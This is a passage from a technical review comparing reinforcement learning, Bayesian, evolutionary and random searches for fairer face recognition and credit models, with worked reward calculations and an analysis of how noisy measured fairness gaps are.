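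Balancing the data alone reduced ArcFace's spread from 1.53 to 1.11, a smaller reduction than the agent achieved on the unbalanced data. In the FaHaNa experiments, by contrast, balancing helped more than changing the network. The comparison is imperfect because the balanced set has only 1.3 million photographs, and average accuracy also fell.

### Learning the margins by gradients

Two years later, Wang and Deng replaced the agent with a gradient-based search in *Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and Deng, 2022). They note that the agent can pick only from a few margins, such as 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, whereas gradients can search all the values in between.

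The new method uses a large training set and a small balanced set with 500 people per group. With w for the network's parameters, m for the margins, and α and β for the step sizes, each round goes like this:

1. The program takes a trial training step with the current margins: w′(m) = w − α ∇L_train(w, m).
2. It measures the difference between groups, L_skew, by running the trial network on the balanced set.
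3. It works out how a small change in the margins would have changed that difference, and updates them: m ← m − β ∇L_skew(w′(m)), where the gradient is with respect to m.
4. It goes back to w and takes the real training step with the new margins.

This works because L_skew depends on distances between faces, which change smoothly as the network changes. The agent's old reward was also built from smooth quantities, so an important reason for using reinforcement learning, its ability to handle a gap based on yes-or-no decisions, never applied here. The margins can also change after every small batch of photographs, whereas the agent adjusted them only after a full pass over the data.

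On the two large datasets, the gradient method had a smaller spread than the agent in all six comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.15 points. Its average accuracy was higher than the agent's in three comparisons and lower in the other three. The version with no margin for the reference group again had the smallest spread on BUPT-Globalface, at 0.39, but it was no more accurate than plain ArcFace for any of the four groups.

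The results on smaller datasets favour the agent. Both papers report tests on the same four training sets of 12,000 people, with different shares of Caucasians, and the results without a margin match exactly. Combining their tables gives these spreads:

| Caucasian share | No margin | Agent | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.64 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2.98 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| 60% | 3.26 | 1.25 | 2.02 |
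| 70% | 3.46 | 1.77 | 2.19 |

The agent has the smaller spread in all four tests and the higher average accuracy in three. The 2022 paper presents its method as superior to the agent, but its table for these small datasets omits the agent. The two methods also measure group differences differently and start from different margins, so the results don't isolate the effect of searching continuously. The evidence that gradients find better margins is mixed, although they are the more natural tool for a smooth objective.

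### Khadka and Paudel's feature selection

Khadka and Paudel's agent selects which borrower features a model can use to predict default. Their dataset has 742,935 records and 158 features. The state is the current set of features, and each action adds or removes one. After every action, the program trains a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and calculates a reward. The agent learns with REINFORCE.

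The reward starts with the model's AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaults a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The other terms depend only on the features:

- a direct cost, for example 8, for each sensitive feature (age, gender or marital status)
- an indirect cost for each feature related to a sensitive one, equal to correlation × 3 / distance in their example
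- a cost for choosing fewer than 8 features or more than 20
- a bonus for each preferred feature, such as total income, credit amount or annuity amount

The formula in the paper has a sign problem:

R = AUC − direct cost + indirect cost + size cost + bonuses

With positive constants, this formula rewards the agent for choosing too many features, or features positively correlated with age. Khadka and Paudel's outline of the algorithm instead subtracts all the penalties. Their charts fit the outline better, since the indirect cost falls during training and the agent settles on roughly 9 to 13 features. The formula is probably a misprint, but using it as printed would produce a very different agent.

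Suppose adding education to the lender's model raises its AUC from 0.68 to 0.70. Education has a correlation of 0.5 with age and a distance of 1.5 from it, so its indirect cost is 0.5 × 3 / 1.5 = 1.

| Version of the reward | Without education | With education |
|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | 0.68 | 1.70 |
| Algorithm outline | 0.68 | −0.30 |

The sign determines whether the agent selects education or avoids it, and the AUC has little effect on that choice. Even education's indirect cost is twice the 0.5 that the reward would gain if the model went from random guessing to a perfect ranking. Halving all the distances would double the indirect costs, so the scale of the distances acts as another penalty weight.

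In the training curves, some early episodes had negative total rewards, while late ones typically earned about 30 to 45. Because AUC is never negative, penalties must have outweighed it in those early episodes. The rise shows that the agent learned to avoid penalized features and perhaps to collect bonuses, but it reveals little about how well the model predicts default.

### A bias score without a fairness gap

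Khadka and Paudel's reward does not compare how the model treats different groups. AUC measures performance across all borrowers together, and the other terms depend only on the list of features and the relationships between them. Suppose two feature sets have the same AUC, costs and bonuses. With the first, the model approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 78% in group B. With the second, it approves 85% and 65%. The reward is the same for both, although the gap between groups is 2 percentage points with the first set and 20 with the second.

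Avoiding sensitive features doesn't guarantee a small gap between groups, because other features can act as proxies for them. Khadka and Paudel warn that income can be such a proxy, yet their reward gives a bonus for choosing total income. The final feature set includes income, a rating of the client's region, and whether the client lives and works in different cities. Finding out whether these features lead to unequal treatment would require comparing the model's decisions across groups.

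The paper instead reports a bias score for the features. Each sensitive feature scores 8, each related feature scores 3 divided by its distance from the nearest sensitive feature, and the rest score 0. In one example, a model uses age, education and income. Age scores 8, education scores 3 / 1.5 = 2 and income scores 0, for a total of 10.

The agent has a higher AUC and a lower bias score than a random forest and a logistic regression. Khadka and Paudel conclude that reducing bias doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the bias score uses nearly the same penalties that the agent was trained to avoid, except that it omits the correlation and counts only the nearest sensitive feature. A low score therefore confirms that the agent learned to follow its reward, but not that the reward led to fairer decisions.

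The total also depends on how many features a model uses, because adding a feature can raise the total but never lower it. This favors a model with eight features over one with many more, even if the smaller model's decisions are less fair. A better test would run a simpler search with the same penalties and then compare approval rates, or true positive rates, for men and women.

*Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) does use the classifier to measure fairness, though still indirectly. One agent selects which pieces of data about a student go into the classifier, and a second agent tries to predict four protected features of the student from the classifier's last hidden layer. If the second agent succeeds, that layer contains information about group membership. This is more direct than checking a list of feature names, but a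 classifier can contain this information without using it to treat groups differently. The system also learns a range of trade-offs between accuracy and bias, so it does not depend on a single penalty weight.

### A patent application for a general search

The system closest to the lender's search is an agent proposed in *Fairness Improvement Through Reinforcement Learning* (Chaloulos, Flother and colleagues, 2020), an IBM patent application. The agent chooses the type of model as well as its settings. It might switch from logistic regression to a neural network, then change the number of layers, the learning rate or how heavily to oversample part of the data. The application describes no experiments, so it is evidence that the idea existed by 2019, when IBM filed it, but not that the idea works.

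Its main example is a credit scoring model that must not be biased by gender. The program measures performance with the F-score, which combines two things: how many of the cases the model flags are correct, and how many of the relevant cases it finds. To measure bias, it picks 100 women and finds 100 men who match them as closely as possible on everything except gender. It then averages the relative difference in credit score between the pairs. The reward is

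R = F-score − 1 if the average difference is above 0.1%, and R = F-score if it is below

In the example, the F-score is 0.8 and the average difference is 10%, so the reward is −0.2. Because F-scores range from 0 to 1, no model that breaks the limit can get a higher reward than one that meets it. The formula therefore enforces a constraint, at least when ranking models.

Like any fixed penalty, however, it gives the agent little help in meeting that constraint. Until the agent finds a model within the limit, it can raise the reward only by improving the F-score. The limit is also very strict. If 99 pairs have identical scores and the last pair differs by 10% because of an imperfect match, the average difference is already 0.1%.

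Matching creates a more serious problem. If the lender removes gender from the inputs and the pairs match exactly on every other input, any model that gives identical inputs identical scores will have an average difference of zero. This is true even if the model relies heavily on income and approves far fewer women than men, because the man and woman in each pair have the same income. The measure can detect direct use of gender, but it misses gaps that arise through other features.

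Chaloulos and colleagues also suggest dividing the F-score by the average difference, which has the same weakness as Muffin's ratio. Removing gender could earn the agent a very large reward without raising women's approval rate.

The application includes a sensible stopping rule. The program can require a model to meet minimum levels of both fairness and performance. If no model does so within the maximum number of rounds, it reports that it found no suitable model, much as Guo and Shi's compression system does.

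## What fairness-aware searches find, and whether reinforcement learning finds more

The published reinforcement learning searches do not establish how much the agent contributes. Studies of the same problem with other search methods have used more datasets and better controls. They show how much fairness a lender can gain by choosing settings, and how much that gain depends on the search method.

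### Fairness varies widely at the same performance

In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) trained about 10,000 configurations of five types of model on each of three datasets. The first contains more than 500,000 applications to open a bank account, a small share of them fraudulent. The second contains school projects seeking donations, and the third is COMPAS, a set of American criminal records that researchers use to predict reoffending. At any given level of performance, the configurations varied widely in fairness.

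The group's earlier paper includes an example from Adult, a set of US census records for predicting income. Among several thousand models, Cruz and colleagues point to one with 0.8% lower accuracy than the most accurate model and 44.8% higher fairness. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, found a similar trade-off with random settings for random forests on COMPAS. Accepting 67% accuracy instead of 69% cut the gap between ethnic groups from 13 points to 4. Picking the best of thousands of measured gaps produces some of that improvement by chance, but the spread is so wide that chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

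A search that considers only performance will usually miss these models. It may even favor less fair ones, because in the bank data the models that caught the most fraud tended to be less fair.

### How Fairband drops weak candidates early

Fairband, which appeared earlier for its way of adjusting the penalty weight, saves money by giving most configurations very little training. In its most aggressive round of elimination, it works like this:

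1. It draws 81 random configurations and trains each on about 1.2% of the training data.
2. It scores them on the validation set by α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness and keeps the best 27.
3. It trains those 27 on 3.7% of the data and keeps the best 9.
4. It trains the 9 on 11% and keeps 3, trains the 3 on 33% and keeps 1, and trains the last one on everything.

If training time is proportional to the amount of data, each stage takes about as long as one full training run, since 81 × 1.2% is roughly 100%. The lender could therefore start with 81 configurations and use about as much training time as five full runs. Fairband also repeats the process with fewer starting configurations and more data for each, in case the results from small samples are misleading. In total, it tries 143 configurations in about the training time of 24 full runs.

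The method assumes that a configuration's early ranking is a good guide to its final one, which is a bigger assumption for fairness than for accuracy. About one application in a hundred in the bank data is fraudulent, so the first sample, with at most about 6,000 applications, contains at most about 60 frauds. The first stage could eliminate a configuration that needs more data before it treats a small group well. Cruz and colleagues did check whether the eliminations helped, and found that the share of Pareto-optimal models rose steadily from stage to stage.

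Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, Fairband learns nothing about which settings are good. Its last random draw is as uninformed as its first.

The comparison on the bank data included Hyperband (the same elimination method without fairness), random search and TPE. TPE (Tree-structured Parzen Estimator) does learn from earlier results. It divides the configurations tried so far into a better and a worse set, estimates how common each setting is in both, and favours settings more typical of the better set. Each method had a budget equal to 24 full training runs, and the results below are averages over 15 searches.

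| Search | Score used in the search | Fraud caught | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperband | Performance | 68.4% | 0.352 |
| Random search | Performance | 68.1% | 0.450 |
| TPE | Performance | 68.5% | 0.337 |
| Fairband, α adjusted automatically | Both | 64.0% | 0.742 |
| Fairband, α = 0.5 | Both | 52.6% | 0.813 |
| Random search, α = 0.5 | Both | 62.6% | 0.686 |
| TPE, α = 0.5 | Both | 59.2% | 0.800 |

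A false positive here is an honest applicant whom the model flags as a fraudster, so the bank refuses to open the account. The last column shows the lowest false positive rate of any age group divided by the highest. A value of 1 would mean that honest applicants in every age group are equally likely to be refused.

The paper's main result is 111% more fairness for 6% less performance, comparing the first row with the fourth. The ratio rises from 0.352 to 0.742, which is 2.11 times as high, and the share of fraud caught falls by 4.4 points from 68.4%, or about 6%. The false positive rate of the worst-treated age group falls from 2.8 times that of the best-treated group to about 1.35 times. Cruz and colleagues estimate that 411 more honest older applicants would get an account each month.

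The 111% also depends on the starting point. Ordinary random search already had a ratio of 0.450, and measured from there the same model is 65% fairer. Hyperband and TPE catch slightly more fraud than random search and have lower ratios, which fits the idea that a stronger search for performance alone goes further into unfair territory. (The differences in fraud caught are tiny, though, and the paper doesn't test whether the three methods differ.)

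The paper also has results for three public datasets, which make it possible to separate the effect of a better score from that of a better search. The next table gives the plain average of performance and fairness on test data, out of 100. The last three searches all had this average as their objective.

| Search | Bank fraud | School projects | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, performance only | 56.6 | 42.9 | 77.9 | 58.3 |
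| Random search, both | 65.6 | 65.0 | 86.2 | 66.0 |
| TPE, both | 69.6 | 64.9 | 87.1 | 66.7 |
| Fairband, both | 67.0 | 68.0 | 90.9 | 74.2 |

Including fairness in the score of a random search gains between 8 and 22 points. Replacing random search with TPE then gains 4 points on the bank data and less than 1 point elsewhere. Fairband gains between 1 and 8 points over random search. Its largest gain is on COMPAS, where it is about equal to the gain from including fairness in the score.

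TPE is the closest of these methods to a reinforcement learning agent, because it uses past scores to decide what to try next. With only 24 full training runs, it had few scores to learn from. On three of the four datasets, trying six times as many configurations helped more than using past scores did.

### Fair Bayesian Optimization

Perrone and colleagues treat fairness as a constraint, so the lender sets a limit ε on the gap and the program searches for the lowest error within that limit. They use Bayesian optimisation with two Gaussian processes, one to predict the error of an untried configuration and the other to predict its fairness gap. Each gives a range of likely values as well as a best guess.

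Let b be the lowest error among the configurations so far that meet the limit. The expected improvement of a new configuration λ is the average amount by which it would beat b, counting zero if it doesn't:

EI(λ) = E[max(0, b − error(λ))]

If the predicted error has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

EI(λ) = (b − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (b − μ) / σ,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The program multiplies this by the probability that the configuration meets the limit, and next trains the configuration for which the product is highest:

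EI(λ) × P(gap(λ) ≤ ε)

Suppose the lender's best fair configuration has an error of 28%, the limit on the gap is 5 points, and the program is considering two new configurations.

| | Predicted error | Predicted gap | Expected improvement | Chance of meeting the limit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26% ± 1 | 7 ± 2 points | 0.0201 | 16% | 0.0032 |
| Second | 27.5% ± 1 | 3 ± 2 points | 0.0070 | 84% | 0.0059 |

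The first would probably be more accurate, but the program trains the second because the first will probably break the limit.

Unlike an agent with a fixed reward of −1, the second Gaussian process learns from the size of every gap, so the program can use the fact that a configuration at 5.5 points is close to the limit. Until a configuration meets the limit, the program ignores error and tries the configuration most likely to meet it.

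Perrone and colleagues let each method try 100 configurations and repeated the searches ten times. When they tuned random forests on Adult with a limit of 5 points on the demographic parity gap, their method reached its best fair model five times faster than random search. In one example run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept trying accurate configurations above the limit and never found a fair one. Random search found one, but it was only as accurate as a model that gives everyone the more common answer. Perrone and colleagues expect all the methods to reach similar models if the budget is large enough.

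They also compared their method with two searches that try to map the whole Pareto frontier. Those searches found better frontiers overall but worse models within the limit, because they used many trials on trade-offs the limit ruled out.

The speed advantage didn't hold up in a test that measured time. Wu and Wang (2021), in *FairAutoML*, gave several methods an hour on one processor core to tune XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees in sequence. Fair Bayesian Optimization did much worse than FLAML, an open-source tuner that doesn't consider fairness during its search. One reason, according to Wu and Wang, is that Fair Bayesian Optimization doesn't account for how long each configuration takes to train. It counts a forest of 1,000 deep trees as one trial, the same as a forest of ten shallow ones. Comparisons between searches therefore need to give each method the same computing time,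 not just the same number of trials.

### Evolutionary searches

Evolutionary searches keep a population of configurations, combine and alter the better ones, and replace the worse ones. In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia (2026) used this method to choose whole pipelines, including which rows and columns of the data to train on. They ran two versions of the search on each of three datasets, one scored on performance alone and one with 20% of the score given to fairness. Each search lasted 30 minutes, and they evaluated 150 final pipelines per dataset for each version.

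They report that including fairness lowered predictive performance by 9.4% on average, improved fairness by 14.5% and cut the amount of data used by 35.7%. The fairness figure is the percentage reduction in a gap, so it can't be compared with Cruz and colleagues' 111%, which is the increase in a ratio. It is also hard to reproduce from the main results table, where the plain average of the nine percentage changes in fairness is an improvement of about 10.5%. The plain average of the twelve changes in performance is a loss of about 11.5%, compared with the reported 9.4%.

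The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −4% | −1% | −5% |
| Credit card default | −30% | −26% | −29% |
| Bank marketing | −29% | −13% | −19% |

On the credit card data, the fairer pipelines found 26% of the positive cases, down from 37%. When a classifier gives fewer people a positive prediction, the rates of positive predictions can differ less between groups, which may explain part of the smaller gap. On Adult, the equalized odds gap stayed close to its maximum, falling from 0.99 to 0.97. Simões and Correia measured the difference between the best and worst treated combinations of age, race and sex, some of which contain very few people.

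A third measure, which compares the groups' error rates at every possible threshold, got worse on two of the three datasets. A search that averages several fairness measures can improve the average while one of them gets worse. Muffin's reward could similarly improve while fairness for either age or body site got worse.

The reduction in data is interesting to a lender that wants a cheaper model, but the experiment can't show that using less data made the pipelines fairer, because the search changed the data, the features and the type of model at the same time.

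d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, present a narrower search that tunes random forests. It has one unusual setting, the share of training rows in which the program flips the recorded group, for example from woman to man. Flipping half the rows makes the column useless as a guide to anything. Flipping all of them makes the forest apply to women what it learned about men, and the other way round. The search has two goals, accuracy and a small demographic parity gap, and returns a set of trade-offs instead of one model.

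This paper includes a random search over the same settings. In all eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, the evolutionary search had a smaller average gap and higher average accuracy than the random search.

| Dataset and groups | Gap, evolutionary | Gap, random | Accuracy, evolutionary | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.073 | 0.090 | 85.5% | 84.4% |
| Adult, sex | 0.164 | 0.180 | 85.6% | 84.2% |
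| COMPAS, race | 0.150 | 0.152 | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.088 | 0.124 | 66.8% | 65.8% |
| German credit, age | 0.058 | 0.096 | 75.6% | 74.4% |

The gaps differ by 0.2 to 3.8 points. This is some of the better evidence that a search that learns can beat random search when fairness counts. It isn't conclusive, because d'Aloisio and colleagues set the number of random draws to about six, the average number of new configurations per generation, and didn't clearly state the total for the whole search.

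### Which settings recur

Regularisation is the setting with the clearest link to fairness in models for tables of data. Perrone and colleagues trained 1,000 random configurations for each combination of model and dataset, then estimated how much of the variation in the demographic parity gap came from each setting. The most important one usually controlled how closely the model could fit the training data:

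| Model | Most important setting for the gap |
|---|---|
| Random forest | Maximum tree depth |
| XGBoost | Penalty on large weights, or number of trees |
| Neural network | Initial learning rate |
| Linear model | Penalty on large weights |

The table includes the learning rate because, with all the networks trained for the same number of passes, a low rate stopped them from fitting the data closely. When Perrone and colleagues fixed the most important setting at its default value, fewer of the random configurations met the fairness limit.

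They explain the link with a linear model that includes group membership as an input with weight w. If group membership is unrelated to the other inputs, moving a person from one group to the other changes their score by exactly w. The decision changes only for people whose score is within w of the threshold. Regularisation shrinks w, so group membership affects fewer people's decisions and the gap narrows. If group membership isn't an input, the same reasoning applies roughly to the combined weight of the inputs that predict it.

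Very strong regularisation produces the constant classifier again, so a lender shouldn't treat it as a fairness setting in its own right. Regularisation helps when the model loses its dependence on the group faster than it loses accuracy.

Simões and Correia found a similar pattern. Their search mostly chose ensembles, which combine many models, when it optimized for performance alone, but it chose logistic regression and other simple models more often when it also optimized for fairness.

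In image classifiers, by contrast, Tan and colleagues found that initialisation and the choice of optimiser had the most consistent influence on accuracy and fairness together. Weight decay, the usual form of regularisation in neural networks, mattered much less, as did batch size and network depth. One possible reason is that a photograph has no separate column for the group, so shrinking the weights doesn't specifically reduce the network's use of group membership.

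Initialisation here means starting either from random weights or from a network already trained on a large collection of general photographs. Starting from a trained network usually improved accuracy, including for the worse-off group, and helped most on small datasets. But it didn't reliably narrow the gap between groups, so a lender looking only at the gap would have missed these gains in accuracy.

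AdamW gave the smallest gap between groups on three of seven datasets, Adam on two, and SGD and Adagrad on one each. Nobody could have known in advance which optimiser would do best on a given dataset, so the optimiser is worth including in a search.

The same is true of the type of model. On the bank data, Fairband's automatic version selected only LightGBM models, which, like XGBoost, build trees in sequence. On Adult, it picked neural networks and single decision trees more often. Random forests had worse trade-offs than LightGBM on both datasets. But in d'Aloisio and colleagues' comparison of five model types, random forests had the best set of trade-offs in five of eight cases.

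A sensible search space for the lender would therefore include several model types and a wide range of regularisation strengths. A search on image data should also include the starting weights and the optimiser. Results depend too much on the dataset to justify fixing any of these at a setting that an earlier study found fair.

### When mitigation does better than tuning

Some training methods, called mitigation methods, reduce unfairness directly, for example by adding a gap penalty to the error that training minimises. Perrone and colleagues compared several of them with tuning alone, using linear models and a limit of 10 points on the demographic parity gap. The table shows the validation error of the best model within the limit.

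| Method | Adult | German credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraint during training (FERM) | 16.4% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| Tuning alone | 17.5% | 19.6% | 30.7% |
| Rebalanced training data (SMOTE) | 17.8% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| Another constraint during training (Zafar) | 18.7% | 27.2% | 41.1% |
| Adversarial training | 23.7% | 22.7% | 32.7% |

FERM had the lowest error on all three datasets, by 1 to 2 points. It can adjust every parameter to improve fairness, whereas tuning can change only a few settings. But tuning beat the other methods, and it works with any type of model and any fairness measure. Tuning the mitigation methods' own settings also improved two of them, so the lender can combine the two approaches.

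Results depend heavily on how strict the fairness limit is. Wu and Wang tuned XGBoost for four hours on a bank marketing dataset and found no configuration with a demographic parity gap of 1 point or less. When they let the search choose among seven types of model, it found some, but those models predicted very badly. With a mitigation method called exponentiated gradient, Wu and Wang easily found models that met the limit and still predicted reasonably well.

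On a set of medical records, tuning alone nearly matched the combined system when the limit was 5 points but did far worse when it was 1 point. On COMPAS, tuning alone found models as good as any from the combined system, provided the search could choose among model types.

Exponentiated gradient retrains a model many times with different weights on the training examples, so one trial can take 10 to 100 times as much computation as ordinary training. It also produces a mixture of models and picks one at random for each decision, which means identical applicants can get different answers.

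Wu and Wang's system therefore tunes first and uses mitigation selectively. It takes the most accurate configuration that breaks the limit and retrains it with mitigation only if two conditions hold:

1. The estimated cost of finding a better fair model is lower with mitigation than with more tuning.
2. The configuration's current error, plus the increase that mitigation has typically caused so far, is below the error of the best fair model.

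Suppose the lender's best fair model has an error of 20%. An unfair configuration has an error of 17%, and mitigation has been adding about 2 points. The projected error after mitigation is 19%, so the second condition holds. If the unfair configuration had an error of 19%, the projection would be 21%, and the program would skip mitigation. In tests with a five-minute budget, this selective approach did better than applying mitigation to every configuration, which wasted most of the time.

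Adding bias mitigation to the search space doesn't guarantee that the search will select it. Cruz and colleagues added exponentiated gradient with decision trees to Fairband's options on the bank data. One such model was on the Pareto frontier, but Fairband selected LightGBM models without mitigation in all 15 runs.

Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for images after running 100 to 200 trials for each method on each dataset. Most mitigation methods didn't reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model. Methods that penalise a specific gap did narrow that gap. On photographs of celebrities, one such penalty cut the average equalized odds gap from 18 points to 6 and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Across the seven datasets, this penalty improved equalized odds on six and reduced accuracy or AUC on six.

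The most dependable method in their benchmark was RandAugment, which makes random changes to the training photographs, such as rotating them, and wasn't designed for fairness. On all seven datasets, the version they selected improved results for both groups on the validation data and on the test data. Yet on five of the seven, the accuracy gap was on average slightly larger than the ordinary model's, because the better-served group often gained more. An agent with a heavy enough gap penalty would have learned to avoid RandAugment.

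A lender could tune several types of model first and turn to mitigation if the fairness limit is very strict, if its infrastructure allows only one type of model, or if tuning meets the limit only with a poor classifier.

### Reinforcement learning against random search

No published experiment appears to have compared a reinforcement learning agent with random search under the same fairness reward and the same budget. Sheng and colleagues compared FaHaNa's search time only with that of MONAS, which also uses reinforcement learning. Neither Wang and Deng nor Khadka and Paudel report testing their agents against random search.

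The closest evidence comes from searches that reward accuracy alone. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared random search with ENAS, a leading method in which a reinforcement learning controller designs networks that share weights. Random search that stopped poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS on both tasks tested, one image and one language.

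In other comparisons, the agent beat random search. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues found in 2017 that their agent's best network was more than 1 percentage point more accurate than the best one from random search on a standard set of small photographs. Elsken and colleagues' survey describes a later experiment on the same photographs, in which reinforcement learning and evolution, a simpler learning method, both ended with error rates of about 3.5%, compared with about 4% for random search.

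Bender and colleagues' 2020 comparison helps reconcile these results. They tested progressively larger and harder search spaces and found that the agent's advantage over random search depends on the problem, with substantial gains on some large, realistic tasks. In a small space where most designs are decent, random search soon finds a good one, so the agent can improve on it only a little.

There is less evidence from pipeline search. Sun, Lin and Bischl's ML-ReinBo (2019) uses reinforcement learning to choose the steps of a pipeline, such as how to process the features and which model to train, and Bayesian optimisation to set each step's hyperparameters. It compared favourably with random search, TPE and two established automated systems. But it combines two methods, so we can't tell from this result how much of the advantage came from reinforcement learning.

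A short calculation shows what an agent is up against. If the lender draws n random configurations, the probability that at least one is in the best fraction q of the search space is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Random configurations | Chance of one in the top 5% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 71% | 21% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 99% | 39% |

FaHaNa and Muffin each ran for 500 episodes. A random search of that length would almost certainly have found a design in the top 1%, whatever the size of the search space. An agent is worth using only if it does noticeably better than that, even though it chooses almost at random in many of its early episodes.

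The calculation isn't conclusive, because the top 1% may not be good enough. If only one configuration in 10,000 combines high accuracy with a small gap, 500 random draws have about a 5% chance of finding one. An agent could find one if the settings that produce it also tend to help on their own, because it could then learn from partial successes. Strict fairness limits may well create search spaces like this, but that has to be tested, and Wu and Wang's result for XGBoost suggests that sometimes there is no such configuration to find.

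Random search also gives the lender better records for re-ranking configurations if the penalty weight changes, because it samples from across the whole search space. An agent trained at c = 1 concentrates on configurations that score well at c = 1, so its records are much less useful for choosing a configuration at c = 5.

Reinforcement learning is easier to justify when the search is truly sequential or when a policy can be reused, as Hansen's was. A bank that trains hundreds of similar credit models a year might reuse one agent often enough to make training it worthwhile.

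### Language-model agents

Recent systems replace the reinforcement learning agent with a language model. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that examines a dataset, suggests which attributes are sensitive, prepares the data and recommends a mitigation method. It then tunes the classifier to meet a fairness limit that the user sets. The user can overrule any of its suggestions.

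Dai and colleagues tested it with five language models, on Adult and on a set of law school records, with a limit of 5 points and a tolerance of 1 point. With a fairness constraint during training, the five versions reached 84.2% to 84.4% accuracy on Adult, with demographic parity gaps of 4.8 to 5.4 points. The language models come from different companies and differ in ability, so such similar results suggest that the outcome depended mostly on the mitigation method and the tuning.

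With adversarial training on the law school data, one version had an accuracy of only 72.5%, while the other four were close to 90%. The paper doesn't specify the tuning method, and its results tables don't include random search as a baseline. FairAgent may well save an inexperienced user a lot of time, which is its stated purpose, but the experiments don't show that a language model finds better settings. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are also old now.

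### The experiment that would settle it

A fair test would give every method the same search space, data, reward and total computing time. The methods should include random search, random search with early elimination, Bayesian optimisation, an evolutionary search and a REINFORCE agent. The agent's computing time should include the runs needed to choose its step size and baseline, since random search has no such settings. All the methods should also be able to stop bad training runs early, because otherwise a gain from shorter trials could be mistaken for a gain from learning.

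One search per method isn't enough. Suppose the difference in final reward between two methods has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from one repetition to the next, and a difference of 1 point would matter to the lender. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of paired repetitions needed is about

(2.8 × 1.5 / 1)² ≈ 18

In each repetition, the researchers should use a new data split and measure the chosen classifier on an audit set. They should repeat the whole test with several penalty weights, including zero. If the agent beats random search by the same amount at every weight, its advantage comes from the search space and is unrelated to fairness.

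This needn't take much computing time for the kind of model a lender uses. The researchers could define a grid of 4,000 configurations, train each one five times and store the predictions, which would take about 11 hours at two seconds per run. Every search method could then look up stored results instead of training models, so the researchers could quickly simulate thousands of searches with any reward formula.

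## How reliably the reward measures a fairness gap

Any search method the lender uses compares configurations by fairness gaps measured on a limited number of people. Even a classifier that treats both groups equally in the long run will usually show some gap on a validation set, because one group's sample happens to contain a few more difficult cases than the other's.

### Why a gap is noisier than accuracy

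Suppose the validation set has 2,200 applicants, half of whom repay. Of the repayers, 1,000 are in group A and 100 in group B. The classifier is right about 80% of all applicants, and its true approval rate for repayers is 80% in both groups, so the true equal opportunity gap is zero. The standard errors, which give the typical size of the chance error, are

accuracy: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,200) ≈ 0.009

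gap: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.042

The gap is about five times as noisy as accuracy, and nearly all of the noise comes from group B. Doubling the number of repayers in group A lowers the gap's standard error only from 4.2 points to 4.1, while doubling the number in group B lowers it to 3.1. Equal opportunity counts only people who repay, so even a large group can give a noisy result. If only 5% of group B repaid, the lender would need 2,000 people from that group to get 100 repayers.

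The measured gap is an absolute value, so a chance error in either direction counts as unfairness. Even when the true gap is zero, the measured gap averages √(2/π) × 4.2, or about 3.3 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every common summary of group differences they examined. For the variance between groups, they could calculate the excess exactly and subtract it. On Adult, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did after this correction.

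The bias grows when a score covers many small groups. If a network is truly 80% accurate on each of nine groups of 50 photographs, an unfairness score that sums each group's distance from overall accuracy would still average about 0.38. The networks in the Muffin experiments scored between 0.35 and 0.54 for groups defined by body site, so noise could be a large part of those scores if several of the groups were that small.

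The bias weakens the fairness penalty in the lender's reward. A classifier that approves 80% of repayers in group A and 70% in group B has a true gap of 10 points, and its measured gap averages about 10.1. The fair classifier has a true gap of zero, but its measured gap averages 3.3. On average, the reward therefore reflects only about two thirds of the true difference between them.

### Choosing the best of many noisy measurements

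A search makes the problem worse because it looks for the best scores, and some of those are lucky. Suppose every configuration in the search space has that same true gap of 10 points, and the errors in the measured gaps are independent. The chance that at least one configuration shows a gap below 1 point is roughly:

| Configurations tried | Chance of a measured gap below 1 point |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
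| 50 | 61% |
| 200 | 98% |

Configurations differ in their true gaps, so a low measured gap is some evidence of a low true gap, and it is stronger evidence when the measurement is less noisy. If true gaps are normally distributed around 10 points with a standard deviation of 3, a configuration with a measured gap of 1 point has an expected true gap of about 7.4 points. With ten times as many repayers in each group, the expected true gap would be 2.8 points.

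The noise also affects what the agent learns. In the earlier worked example, a reward 0.04 above the baseline made the agent more likely to choose strong regularisation. At a penalty weight of 1, one standard error in the gap is enough to produce that difference. With a fixed validation set, the same classifier gets the same error every time, so the errors don't average out over many updates as they would if they were new in each episode. The agent therefore learns to favour settings that happen to suit those 100 repayers, and picking the top score from its record at the end favours lucky measurements again.

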